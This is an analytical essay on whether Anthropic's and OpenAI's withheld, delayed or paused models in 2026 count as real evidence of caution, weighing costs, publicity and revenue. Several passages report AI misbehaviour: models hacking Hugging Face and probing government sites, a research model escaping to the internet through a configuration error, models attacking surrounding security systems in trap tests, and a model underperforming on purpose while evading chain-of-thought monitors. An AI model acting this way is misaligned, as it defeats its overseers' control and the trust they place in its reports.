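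The game also has only one developer, but a real head start can end when a competitor releases a similar model. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute has shortened its estimate of how long AI hacking abilities take to double, from eight months to 4.7, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the faster trend. Fable 5 may not have ended the head start in June, because its safeguards are supposed to keep the dangerous abilities from attackers. The game doesn't include safeguards, so its 24 weeks can't be compared directly with Anthropic's nine.

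A head start is also wasted if defenders don't use it. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company wrote that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that open-source maintainers had fixed 97, or about 6%, of the 1,596 flaws the project had disclosed to them.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Gans (2026) asks how to make defenders use the time that early access gives them. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank has to repair the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to get in. Liability for harm gives the bank a reason to use its early access well.

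More liability isn't always better, though. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly will hurry, and the bank may then spend more on defence than it saves in expected harm. Gans finds that a longer head start generally justifies at least as much liability as a shorter one, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker still lacks access to the model. If everyone else loses a lot by waiting for the model, a shorter head start with partial liability may be better, and in some conditions the best policy is to release the model immediately or not at all. Liability suits banks better than it suits volunteers who maintain open-source code. The volunteers are short of time, so money and staff would help them more.

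### What Anthropic gave up

In the game that Landolt and colleagues describe, a developer that cared nothing for defenders would release its model immediately, since delay would cost it something and bring it nothing. Giving defenders any head start would therefore be evidence of caution. This inference fails if partners' fees and publicity make up for the lost sales, because a reckless developer could then choose the same plan for the money.

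In the earlier worked example, a launch was worth 100, and observers could learn nothing from withholding once the developer's net sacrifice fell to 35 or less. Suppose that partners pay 30 for access, and that a public version a few weeks later recovers another 40 that the developer would otherwise have lost. The net sacrifice is then 100 − 30 − 40 = 30, so reckless developers withhold as well.

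Anthropic has not published what the restricted release cost it, but some of the gains and losses are known. The company went nine weeks without selling its best model to the public, though it kept selling its Opus models. Many customers who wanted something better could buy Fable 5 in June, so Anthropic delayed some of those sales rather than losing them. Its own staff used the model throughout. The $4 million in donations was a sunk cost, but a small one for a company of Anthropic's size. The free usage may have cost much more, but a company that cared only about profit might also offer Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase free trials to keep them as paying customers.

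Refusing to sell the model to anyone would have been stronger evidence of Anthropic's caution, because the company would have earned no fees and won no partners, but it would have done less good. Early access puts defenders ahead of attackers, who would keep their lead under an embargo. A developer that wants to protect people therefore has good reason to give selected partners access, even though this is less convincing evidence of caution. Observers who gave credit only for sacrifice would discourage that choice.

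Fable 5's safeguards may be better evidence of a sacrifice. Anthropic annoys a paying customer each time it diverts a legitimate request to a weaker model, and a company that cared less about misuse would set the filters more loosely. Anthropic expected these diversions to become rarer as it improved the filters, so the sacrifice should shrink with time. But Anthropic is making it on a model it sells, and customers can see some of it.

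## Delays and cancellations in late 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 although none of its rules required it to. Four months later, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model, applying a rule from its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023. By the end of November, OpenAI had also stopped some of its training twice and cancelled a launch, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Most of these decisions have known dates, so outsiders can estimate their cost more closely than in the earlier cases.

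### Rules that companies write for themselves

If a developer breaks a published promise to stop under certain conditions, staff may leave and customers may doubt its other promises. In the worked example, this penalty can make a withheld launch weaker evidence of caution. A reckless developer there got 100 by launching and 70 by withholding, provided observers took withholding as proof of caution. If breaking a promise reduces the developer's payoff by B, launching is worth only 100 − B. When B is above 30, a reckless developer does better by withholding, so observers can no longer treat a withheld model as proof of caution. Once B reaches 65, all the reckless developers can withhold along with the cautious ones, and observers then learn nothing from a withheld model.

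A heavy penalty therefore makes a company follow a rule, but its compliance reveals little about how cautious it is. The public may prefer such a rule, since it keeps the dangerous model off the market whether or not the company is cautious. Observers can still learn something from a company's decision to adopt the rule, because a company that expects to break it has more to lose by adopting it.

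AI companies can also rewrite their rules. If B is the penalty for breaking a rule and R is the trust a company would lose by rewriting it, the effective penalty is the smaller of the two. A rule that can be changed with little loss of trust therefore does little to restrain a company that wants to escape it. A company that obeys such a rule even when obeying means a large loss gives good evidence of caution.

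In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause training from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios reported that Anthropic warned in the new text that a pause by one developer, while others continued without strong protections, "could result in a world that is less safe". The worry is that the careful company would fall behind and careless ones would have the most powerful models.

LessWrong user RogerDearnaley later illustrated this kind of reasoning with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. A developer might think AI has about an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only 60% if someone else in the race does. By those estimates, stopping alone makes a bad outcome more likely.

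Critics have answered a similar argument in Amodei's November essay, where he called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that a company racing to stay in front makes everyone else race too, and pointed out that Amodei accepts that a company can set a good example from second place. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He was not recommending that Anthropic stop alone, but his argument points to a weakness in the February text, which assumes that others would carry on even though a pause might change what they do.

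Whether or not the policy change was right, it made Anthropic's promises less informative. The company already had competitors when it made the commitment, so the danger of stopping alone was not new. Observers now know that Anthropic will drop a safety commitment if it decides that keeping it would do harm. That may be sensible, but they can't tell which other commitments it would drop for the same reason.

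On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was revising its safety framework too, eleven days after it warned that Astra might have reached the framework's highest level for hacking ability. Most of the text dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI said it needed rules that covered training as well as release. OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra while it worked on the new version, though the timing looks bad because a company facing an inconvenient threshold has an incentive to change it.

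### Astra: four weeks from warning to launch

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was "critical", and slowed development |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was "critical" |
| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra |
| About 20 September | Stopped training its most capable models |
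| 28 September | Dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Launched GPT-6.2 Astra |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. On 7 August OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either, but it slowed development because it could not rule out the possibility.

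That choice is the episode's best evidence of caution. OpenAI ran the evaluations and interpreted the results itself, so a reckless company under the same rule could have concluded that its model fell just short of the threshold, and few outsiders could have contradicted it. Axios said this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay.

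OpenAI also had selfish reasons to slow down. Its models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before, and a similar incident with a stronger model could have brought lawsuits and new laws. Right after the break-in, OpenAI paused its leading models on any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. A purely selfish company might have done the same. But Astra had not been involved in the break-in, and a less careful company could have used that as a reason to keep it on schedule.

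OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In tests by experts, Astra built a complete attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a file in a well-protected browser. It refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model given a very hard hacking task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not separate the improvements it made during the delay from those it had already planned.

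OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI called the trend serious but launched the model the same day, noting that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. A more cautious developer might have waited until it had a better way to monitor the model. OpenAI was willing to accept a delay of some weeks for safety, but it launched Astra before it had solved every problem it knew about.

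OpenAI had never announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how long it delayed the model. The launch came 27 days after the warning. Ordinary testing would have taken up some of that time, but the training pause had started earlier, in July according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Four weeks is therefore a fair guess at the delay. Most customers waited a few more days because OpenAI gave the model to selected organisations first, and only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities.

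OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place in the market by delaying. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the week of the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. But OpenAI said Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research without giving a figure. A rough one is possible. According to Axios, OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors. If each costs $2.50 an hour (an assumption, since OpenAI has not published its costs), leaving them all idle for two weeks would cost

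100,000 × 24 × 14 × $2.50 = $84 million.

The true figure for a run of that size is probably lower, because smaller training runs continued and OpenAI could have moved processors to other work.

OpenAI may eventually spend more on its new monitoring system than the pause cost it, because the expense is ongoing and grows with every customer. The company estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. From September it also monitored customers' use of Astra whenever the model was using tools. The spending is partly self-protective, since another break-in would badly hurt OpenAI.

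### A second pause, shorter than it looked

On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had again stopped training its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon reported the decision alongside news that OpenAI's agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites that summer. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the direct cause was a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September.

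OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place, but stopped training again about three weeks later. The August safeguards had evidently not been enough, so although the first pause may have been sincere, it ended before OpenAI had secured its systems.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. It must therefore have begun around 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. The pause ended six days after the announcement, but OpenAI did not disclose that training had resumed until 23 October. Anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted at least four weeks.

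Observers are supposed to judge an installment cost by whether the sender keeps incurring it. If a company announces the start of a pause promptly but the end three weeks late, they credit it for a cost it is no longer bearing. OpenAI may have delayed its announcement so that the maintainers of Brotli, a widely used data compression program, could first publish a fix for a serious flaw. OpenAI had found the flaw while testing its defences, and it disclosed the flaw and the resumption on the same day. Even so, it could have announced the restart without mentioning Brotli.

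Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. This was a real test, but OpenAI both designed it and judged the result. On the assumption used above, 100,000 idle processors would have cost $66 million over the 11 days.

An ordinary company would also stop to repair its systems after a model escaped, so OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence of caution than a pause that no incident prompted. But OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models, when it could have stopped only the work on the model that escaped.

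### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, called the decision a delay, while other outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model. Both descriptions fit, because customers never got GPT-6.1 Astra but did get a successor seven weeks after the announcement.

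According to NPR, the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. (The later section on models that could not have been launched considers whether any sensible company would have held back such a model.) The timing was commercially awkward, because OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day with a speech by Altman. It was better for the company's dealings with officials, as its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House meeting of AI executives that same day.

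OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its service for programmers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers who wanted something better than GPT-6 Astra waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned, depending on the intended launch date.

OpenAI's customers fared fairly well after the cancellation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and cost less than a third as much to run. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as the cancelled one, so customers who didn't need the strongest version had an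 upgrade in the meantime.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in November, when OpenAI's best public model was two months old. The same test suggests that this did OpenAI little harm. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points and GPT-6 Astra by 5.2, so GPT-6 Astra scored 0.3 points higher than Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence about the market as a whole, because OpenAI chose the test and Fable's score excludes nine tasks that a fallback model handled. But OpenAI probably gave up much less by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra than the word "scrapped" implies. It lost a few weeks of sales of an improved version, but it still had a competitive model to sell.

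### Anthropic puts off its next model

In September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic nevertheless launched Fable 5.2 in November. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from other areas to safety and security work for this period, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft.

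The announcement covered other delays, which helps explain why the press described it so differently. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because the software that detects misuse was not yet good enough. The company had also limited employees' use of another model while it improved its monitoring. The quoted passage does not name the models or give dates, so outsiders can't estimate what either decision cost.

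Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the training delay was not a response to a security incident, or to any credible concern that one had happened, according to Amodei. Even a company with little interest in safety has an obvious reason to stop after a break-in, but it has no such reason when nothing has gone wrong. No published rule required the delay either, since Anthropic had removed its pause commitment in February. Both facts make the delay better evidence of caution, if it was real, but they also make it harder to check, because outsiders have no incident to investigate and can't observe a training run that hasn't started.

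Another LessWrong commenter, Afterimage, doubted that Amodei would fake a pause now, since he would lose trust for very little gain, but thought he might do so in the last few months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Yoder made the same point about states that cooperate until they have gained power. If Afterimage is right, an honest delay in 2026 is poor evidence that a developer would be honest in those last months, when honesty would matter most.

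Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. However, OpenAI had also just lost 25 days to two training pauses, and it held some runs back for longer. Anthropic therefore probably lost less than six weeks of ground to its main rival.

The postponement may not have left any computers idle, since a company that delays pretraining can use the same processors to improve existing models or serve customers. Moving the staff was a clearer sacrifice. A hundred people working elsewhere for six weeks comes to 600 weeks of work, or between eleven and twelve years for one person.

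In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic sometimes did the right thing even when it hurt the company in the short term, sometimes didn't, and was sometimes forced to act by circumstances outsiders could not easily see.

The announcement also came 11 days after Anthropic's stock-market debut, which had raised $81 billion, the most for any new listing, according to the Associated Press. A company that wanted to use its caution to attract investors would have announced the delay before selling the shares. By announcing it afterwards, Anthropic avoided the risk that investors would pay less because of the delay. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently", so it is unclear whether the decision came before the listing.

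The money made the delay easier to afford. In future, Anthropic's shareholders can sell when it holds back a model, and its executives will see the share price fall. A delay that the company maintains under that pressure would be stronger evidence of caution than this one.

Amodei also had a political audience. Most of the essay proposes legislation, and he presented Anthropic's own measures as a demonstration that the company believed in the principles behind those proposals. A new Congress was due to take office in January, at about the time the six weeks would end. Both an honest campaigner and a company trying to shape the law in its own interest would want to act on the proposals first.

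### Delaying sales and delaying research

Only one of the two kinds of delay, a delay in training, directly slows the company's own progress, so a company that wants to win the race should find it harder to accept.

| Decision | Length | What customers missed | What the company's researchers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra | About 4 weeks | GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks of some training, and some Astra work for longer |
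| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | Nothing at once | Training of the most capable models |
| OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra | 17–47 days | The improvement over GPT-6 Astra | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Nothing yet; the next Claude may come later | The next model, for at least 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | 14 days for each frontier model | Nothing | Use of each new model in capabilities research |

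The difference may be smaller than it looks. Lifland used a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate how far Anthropic's 42-day delay in pretraining would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, then use the better methods in the postponed run.

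Lifland expected a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day rule. If the company kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland wants AI development to go more slowly than Anthropic does. But a short wait could matter more than a long delay because it recurs with every frontier model, while the delay happens only once. After four such models the waits add up to 56 days, though each one sets research back by less than two weeks because the researchers still have the previous model.

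The 14-day rule also limits a company's internal use of its model, which a patient but reckless developer would especially want to keep. Such a developer might accept lost sales to look responsible, as long as it could keep using its best model to build a better one. Patell and Guest raised this problem with lost revenue as a signal. The limit addresses the problem directly because it holds back the research that would put the company ahead.

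Anthropic's 14-day limit is still modest. It is much longer than the 24-hour review that the company carried out before its staff began using Mythos Preview widely in February, but only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei's essay proposes as a legal waiting period for every frontier developer. Lifland estimated that the longer period would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

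Anthropic's worry about being the only company to stop can explain the gap between 14 days and 60, since it would lose ground if it waited for months while others did not. If so, a two-week wait is roughly as much as Anthropic will slow its own research without a law that binds its rivals. Lotz reported that the company called the rule experimental. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it can end the experiment at any time.

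## The objection that withholding is publicity

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and delayed its next model in the same year that it first sold shares to the public. A company about to sell shares wants investors, customers and officials to talk about it, and a product too dangerous to sell attracts that attention. The most common objection to treating these decisions as evidence of caution is that if announcing a dangerous model brings in as much attention, investment or sales as launching it would, then withholding benefits the developer, and a reckless developer would do it too.

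A strong model also makes news when its developer launches it, so only the extra attention that comes from withholding it counts as a gain. In the earlier worked example, publicity worth half as much as the launch led 40% of reckless developers to withhold alongside the cautious ones.

### Invented danger, advertised danger and sincere profit

People who call a withheld model a publicity stunt can mean that the developer invented the danger, that the developer is using a real danger as an advertisement, or that the developer sincerely fears the danger and profits anyway.

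Marcus came closest to saying that Anthropic had invented the danger. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* (April 2026), he argued that one demonstration ran with a protective feature turned off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt that "we were played". Yet he also thought the demonstration proved that regulation and technical defences needed work, so he was accusing Anthropic of exaggerating the danger rather than inventing it. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), Malik, a technology writer and investor, found the model's name revealing, pointing out that a mythos was originally a story "you receive rather than verify".

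The charge that withholding is advertising can hold even if the danger is real. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, endorsed an explanation by Brian Phillips of The Ringer for why people who build AI keep talking about how it might destroy humanity. Phillips wrote that wildly overwrought claims had driven the industry from the start, many of them about its products' destructive potential, and that it had used the "too dangerous to release" move before. Claiming that a model is dangerous also implies that it is capable. A fund manager who hears that a model can break into well-protected computers may conclude that it could also greatly improve the fund's returns. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ acknowledged that a reputation for dangerous capability could be good publicity, but found substantial grounds for Anthropic's caution.

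Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is the main proponent of the idea that Anthropic is sincere and profits anyway.

Only the charge of invention accuses the developer of lying, but all three charges weaken the signal, because its strength depends on what a reckless developer would do in the same position. If developers can invent dangers without getting caught, a reckless one can look cautious without having a good model. If real dangers are good advertising, it needs a good model but no concern for safety. If sincere caution is profitable, a reckless developer has a reason to imitate it, though it may not be able to keep doing so.

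Some sceptics also argue from Anthropic's history. Marcus's charge that the same people have run the same routine since GPT-2 needs a qualification, which Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* supplied in correcting an earlier article by the same writer. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, but OpenAI's policy team, under Clark, decided to withhold it. Only one of Anthropic's founders therefore had a clear part in both that decision and Anthropic's own, which is weak evidence of a seven-year plan.

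Rival developers have made a version of this complaint in their sales pitches. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by pointing to its biology safeguards, which are so strict that biologists joke about them. A rival may win customers by persuading them that the safeguards are excessive, so its opinion is poor evidence about the danger. The pitch is more informative about buyers, since salespeople would soon drop it if buyers liked strict safeguards. But the report of the pitch comes from Amodei, who was trying to show that safety costs Anthropic money.

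### What the Mythos announcement earned

The announcement got attention. Marcus recalled a widely shared post by Axios, an alarmed Thomas Friedman in the New York Times, and hushed meetings in Washington, after which Anthropic's valuation leapt. The valuation did rise sharply that spring, but the company's sales were already growing fast before the announcement.

AI companies often report a "run rate", typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). On 6 April, the day before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic said its run rate had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the figures for the months in between. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites $65 billion at the end of July, and Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates $80 billion at the end of October. The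 valuations come from Fortune (2026) and Bhuiyan's (2026) *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

| 2026 | Run rate | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February | $14 billion | $380 billion |
| March | $19 billion | |
| 6 April, the day before the announcement | Over $30 billion | |
| May | Over $47 billion | $965 billion |
| End of July | $65 billion | |
| End of October | $80 billion (estimate) | |
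| 19 November, first day of trading | | $1.3 trillion |

Anthropic's run rate more than doubled in the roughly two months between February and 6 April, then took almost four months to double again. If the announcement brought in new business, it wasn't enough to keep growth at its earlier pace. But growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and it might have slowed even more without the announcement.

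Anthropic's valuation, the figure sceptics cite most, rose proportionally less than its sales. In February investors valued the company at about 27 times its run rate (380/14). In May, seven weeks after it announced its dangerous model, they valued it at about 21 times (965/47). The lower multiple doesn't prove that the publicity was worthless, because investors also tend to pay lower multiples for larger companies. But the growth in sales is enough to explain the rise in valuation that Marcus noticed.

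Quarterly revenue seems to give the sceptics more support. Sacra's figures show it rising from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which began six days before the announcement. But Anthropic had already reached an annual run rate of $30 billion by 6 April, or $7.5 billion a quarter, which accounts for about two-fifths of the increase. FutureSearch, citing the company's prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares), counts more than 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier, but for many months of that year nobody outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos.

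Fortune attributed Anthropic's momentum that spring to a surge of consumers, the spread of its programming tool Claude Code among businesses, and the debut of Mythos. Even if someone could isolate Mythos's contribution, it would combine the effect of withholding the model with the effect of having it. An investor who learned in April that Anthropic could build such a model had good reason to want shares whether or not the public could use it. Isolating the effect of withholding would require comparing Anthropic with an identical company that released the same model on the same day, which might have received as much press coverage and would also have had sales from the model.

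Nolan reported that word of Mythos leaked in March, before Anthropic had announced anything. Some customers and investors may therefore have reacted to the model before 7 April, so the "before" figures may include some of its effect. But the leak was about a powerful model, and that news would have helped Anthropic under any release plan.

### Thompson's argument that safety is good business

In June 2026, after Anthropic released Fable 5, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that he sympathised with people who saw the company's warnings as marketing. However, he was impressed by Fable and accepted that the cautious release of Mythos had been justified. He wanted to explain why Anthropic's safety decisions so often suited its business.

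He starts from the economics of AI. Developers lose billions building leading models, and competitors soon offer something nearly as good for free. To escape this, a developer needs to own the product that people work in all day, which means replacing the software companies that now stand between it and the user. It also needs records of real use to train better models. And it would benefit from making it harder for rivals to build their own models.

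Thompson points out that Anthropic can pursue each of these aims in the name of safety. He expects it to restrict programmers' direct access to its models and steer people towards its own products. With Fable, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of business customers it had promised to keep no data from. It said it needed the data to catch people who evade the safeguards, and that it would not train on it. It also planned to secretly make Fable worse at helping people develop leading language models, a change it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it agreed to pass such requests openly to a weaker model instead.

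Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere, and that these justifications work because, to the company, "they aren't justifications". Anthropic believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough, so it sees whatever strengthens it as making the world safer. Its researchers get to build something momentous and feel responsible while doing it. OpenAI, by contrast, spent years divided over whether it was a laboratory or a consumer company, and lost many people to Anthropic. Thompson compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving decisions as good for users, and was often right. He respects this arrangement but also fears it, because people convinced of their good intentions can excuse a great deal.

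If Thompson is right, observers should be careful about counting Anthropic's safety decisions as sacrifices. But a reckless company wouldn't necessarily get the same benefits. The advantage he describes depends on employees who believe in the mission, and they are best placed to notice if the leadership doesn't. A company that only pretended to care might recruit them but would have trouble keeping them. Customers and investors would be easier to fool because they see much less.

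Thompson's examples also concern the conditions Anthropic attached to a model it was selling. Keeping customers' data might help a company train its next model, but withholding a model from customers produces no data. His argument therefore applies better to Fable's terms of use than to the nine weeks in which the public had no Mythos-class model.

He did suggest checking part of it by watching whether the data policy drove customers away. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) listed the data policy in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as one of several reasons for a disappointing third quarter, along with unpopular Opus models and strong competition from Astra. That is only one commentator's explanation, but it suggests that safety and profit coincided less than they had seemed to in June.

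Anthropic's own marketing also suggests that strict safeguards don't attract customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic, possibly a week from publishing its prospectus, was advertising how seldom its newest safeguards would interrupt people. It promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI, which was further from a share sale, was warning that Astra's safeguards might block legitimate work. Anthropic would hardly have promised fewer interruptions at that moment if strict safeguards attracted buyers. Its reputation for safety seems to help it more with recruits than with people who use its models all day.

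### Costs that publicity does not repay

In outside tests, the UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both found real advances in the model's hacking abilities, which largely answers the charge that Anthropic invented the danger. These findings don't address the other two charges. A real danger is more effective as advertising than a fake one because journalists can confirm it.

Defenders therefore need to show that Anthropic lost something that attention could not replace. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company over a leaked draft of a federal AI bill, and Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February to June, which he said had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

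A lead over competitors may well be a loss that publicity can't make up for, because it runs out whether or not the company uses it. Constantin notes that Anthropic said the same month that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By that measure, Anthropic went without a public product for about half of its eight-month lead over Chinese competitors. The real loss was smaller, because Anthropic's own staff had the model throughout and testing would have taken up some of those four months anyway.

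Talking about danger can also bring political trouble. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its stance on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders may sue over one they left out, so the warning doesn't establish that the risk is large.

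The events of June are stronger evidence. Days after Fable 5 came out, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using it or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had told officials in April how dangerous its model was, and now it had to persuade them that this particular danger was small.

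A developer that exaggerates a danger also risks being believed. That risk makes the publicity less valuable, so a warning is somewhat more credible. But the order came after Anthropic had released the model. A reckless company could avoid the risk by keeping the frightening model to itself and selling customers a different one.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a poorer example, although it has cost the company government business. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That refusal may well be evidence of principle, but it applied to certain uses of models the company already sold, so it isn't evidence of what withholding a model costs.

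The prospectus is also weak evidence of whether danger appeals to investors. Nolan stressed how strange it was for a company to warn shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an extraordinary warning can still be brief. If Anthropic's executives believed that fear attracted investors, they passed up their best chance to use it. They may have thought it worked on journalists but not on pension funds, or lawyers may have chosen the wording.

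### Whether caution should pay

Rewarding caution may be good even if it makes caution harder to recognise. In the worked example, more developers withheld a dangerous model as publicity became more valuable. Observers learned less as a result, but fewer dangerous models reached the public. A government that mainly wants to keep such models off the market should welcome the publicity that companies gain by withholding them.

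Amodei has made a related case for Anthropic's whole strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". The company tries to show that a frontier developer can behave responsibly, so that others have to match it. This works best if responsible behaviour is profitable, because rivals will then copy it even if they don't share the beliefs behind it. If Anthropic succeeds, its caution will be less distinctive because other developers will have adopted it too.

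However, publicity makes the announcement worthwhile for a company whether or not its model is dangerous. One company's false alarm can also discredit another company's true warning. Phillips and Marcus were both less inclined to believe Anthropic because they had heard similar claims before. Marcus remembered rumours in 2024 that OpenAI had a model, o1, that was too dangerous to release.

Withholding a model may not win much public goodwill. In remarks that Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei denied that warnings about AI had caused public distrust. He said that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the tech industry, and "always suspect" a new scheme against them. If he is right about how people feel, most people will take an announcement of restraint as one more scheme. The rewards would then have to come from investors, officials, business customers and recruits.

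### Four tests

Observers can't measure how much a developer gained from publicity, but they can ask four questions that help to separate the accusations.

| | GPT-2 | Early Claude | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer announce the decision? | Yes | Not at the time | Yes |
| Could outsiders examine the evidence? | A few journalists and partners | No | Partners and a government institute |
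| Did it sell access meanwhile? | No | No reported sales | Yes, after a free period |
| Would it have withheld in silence? | Unknown | It did | Unknown |

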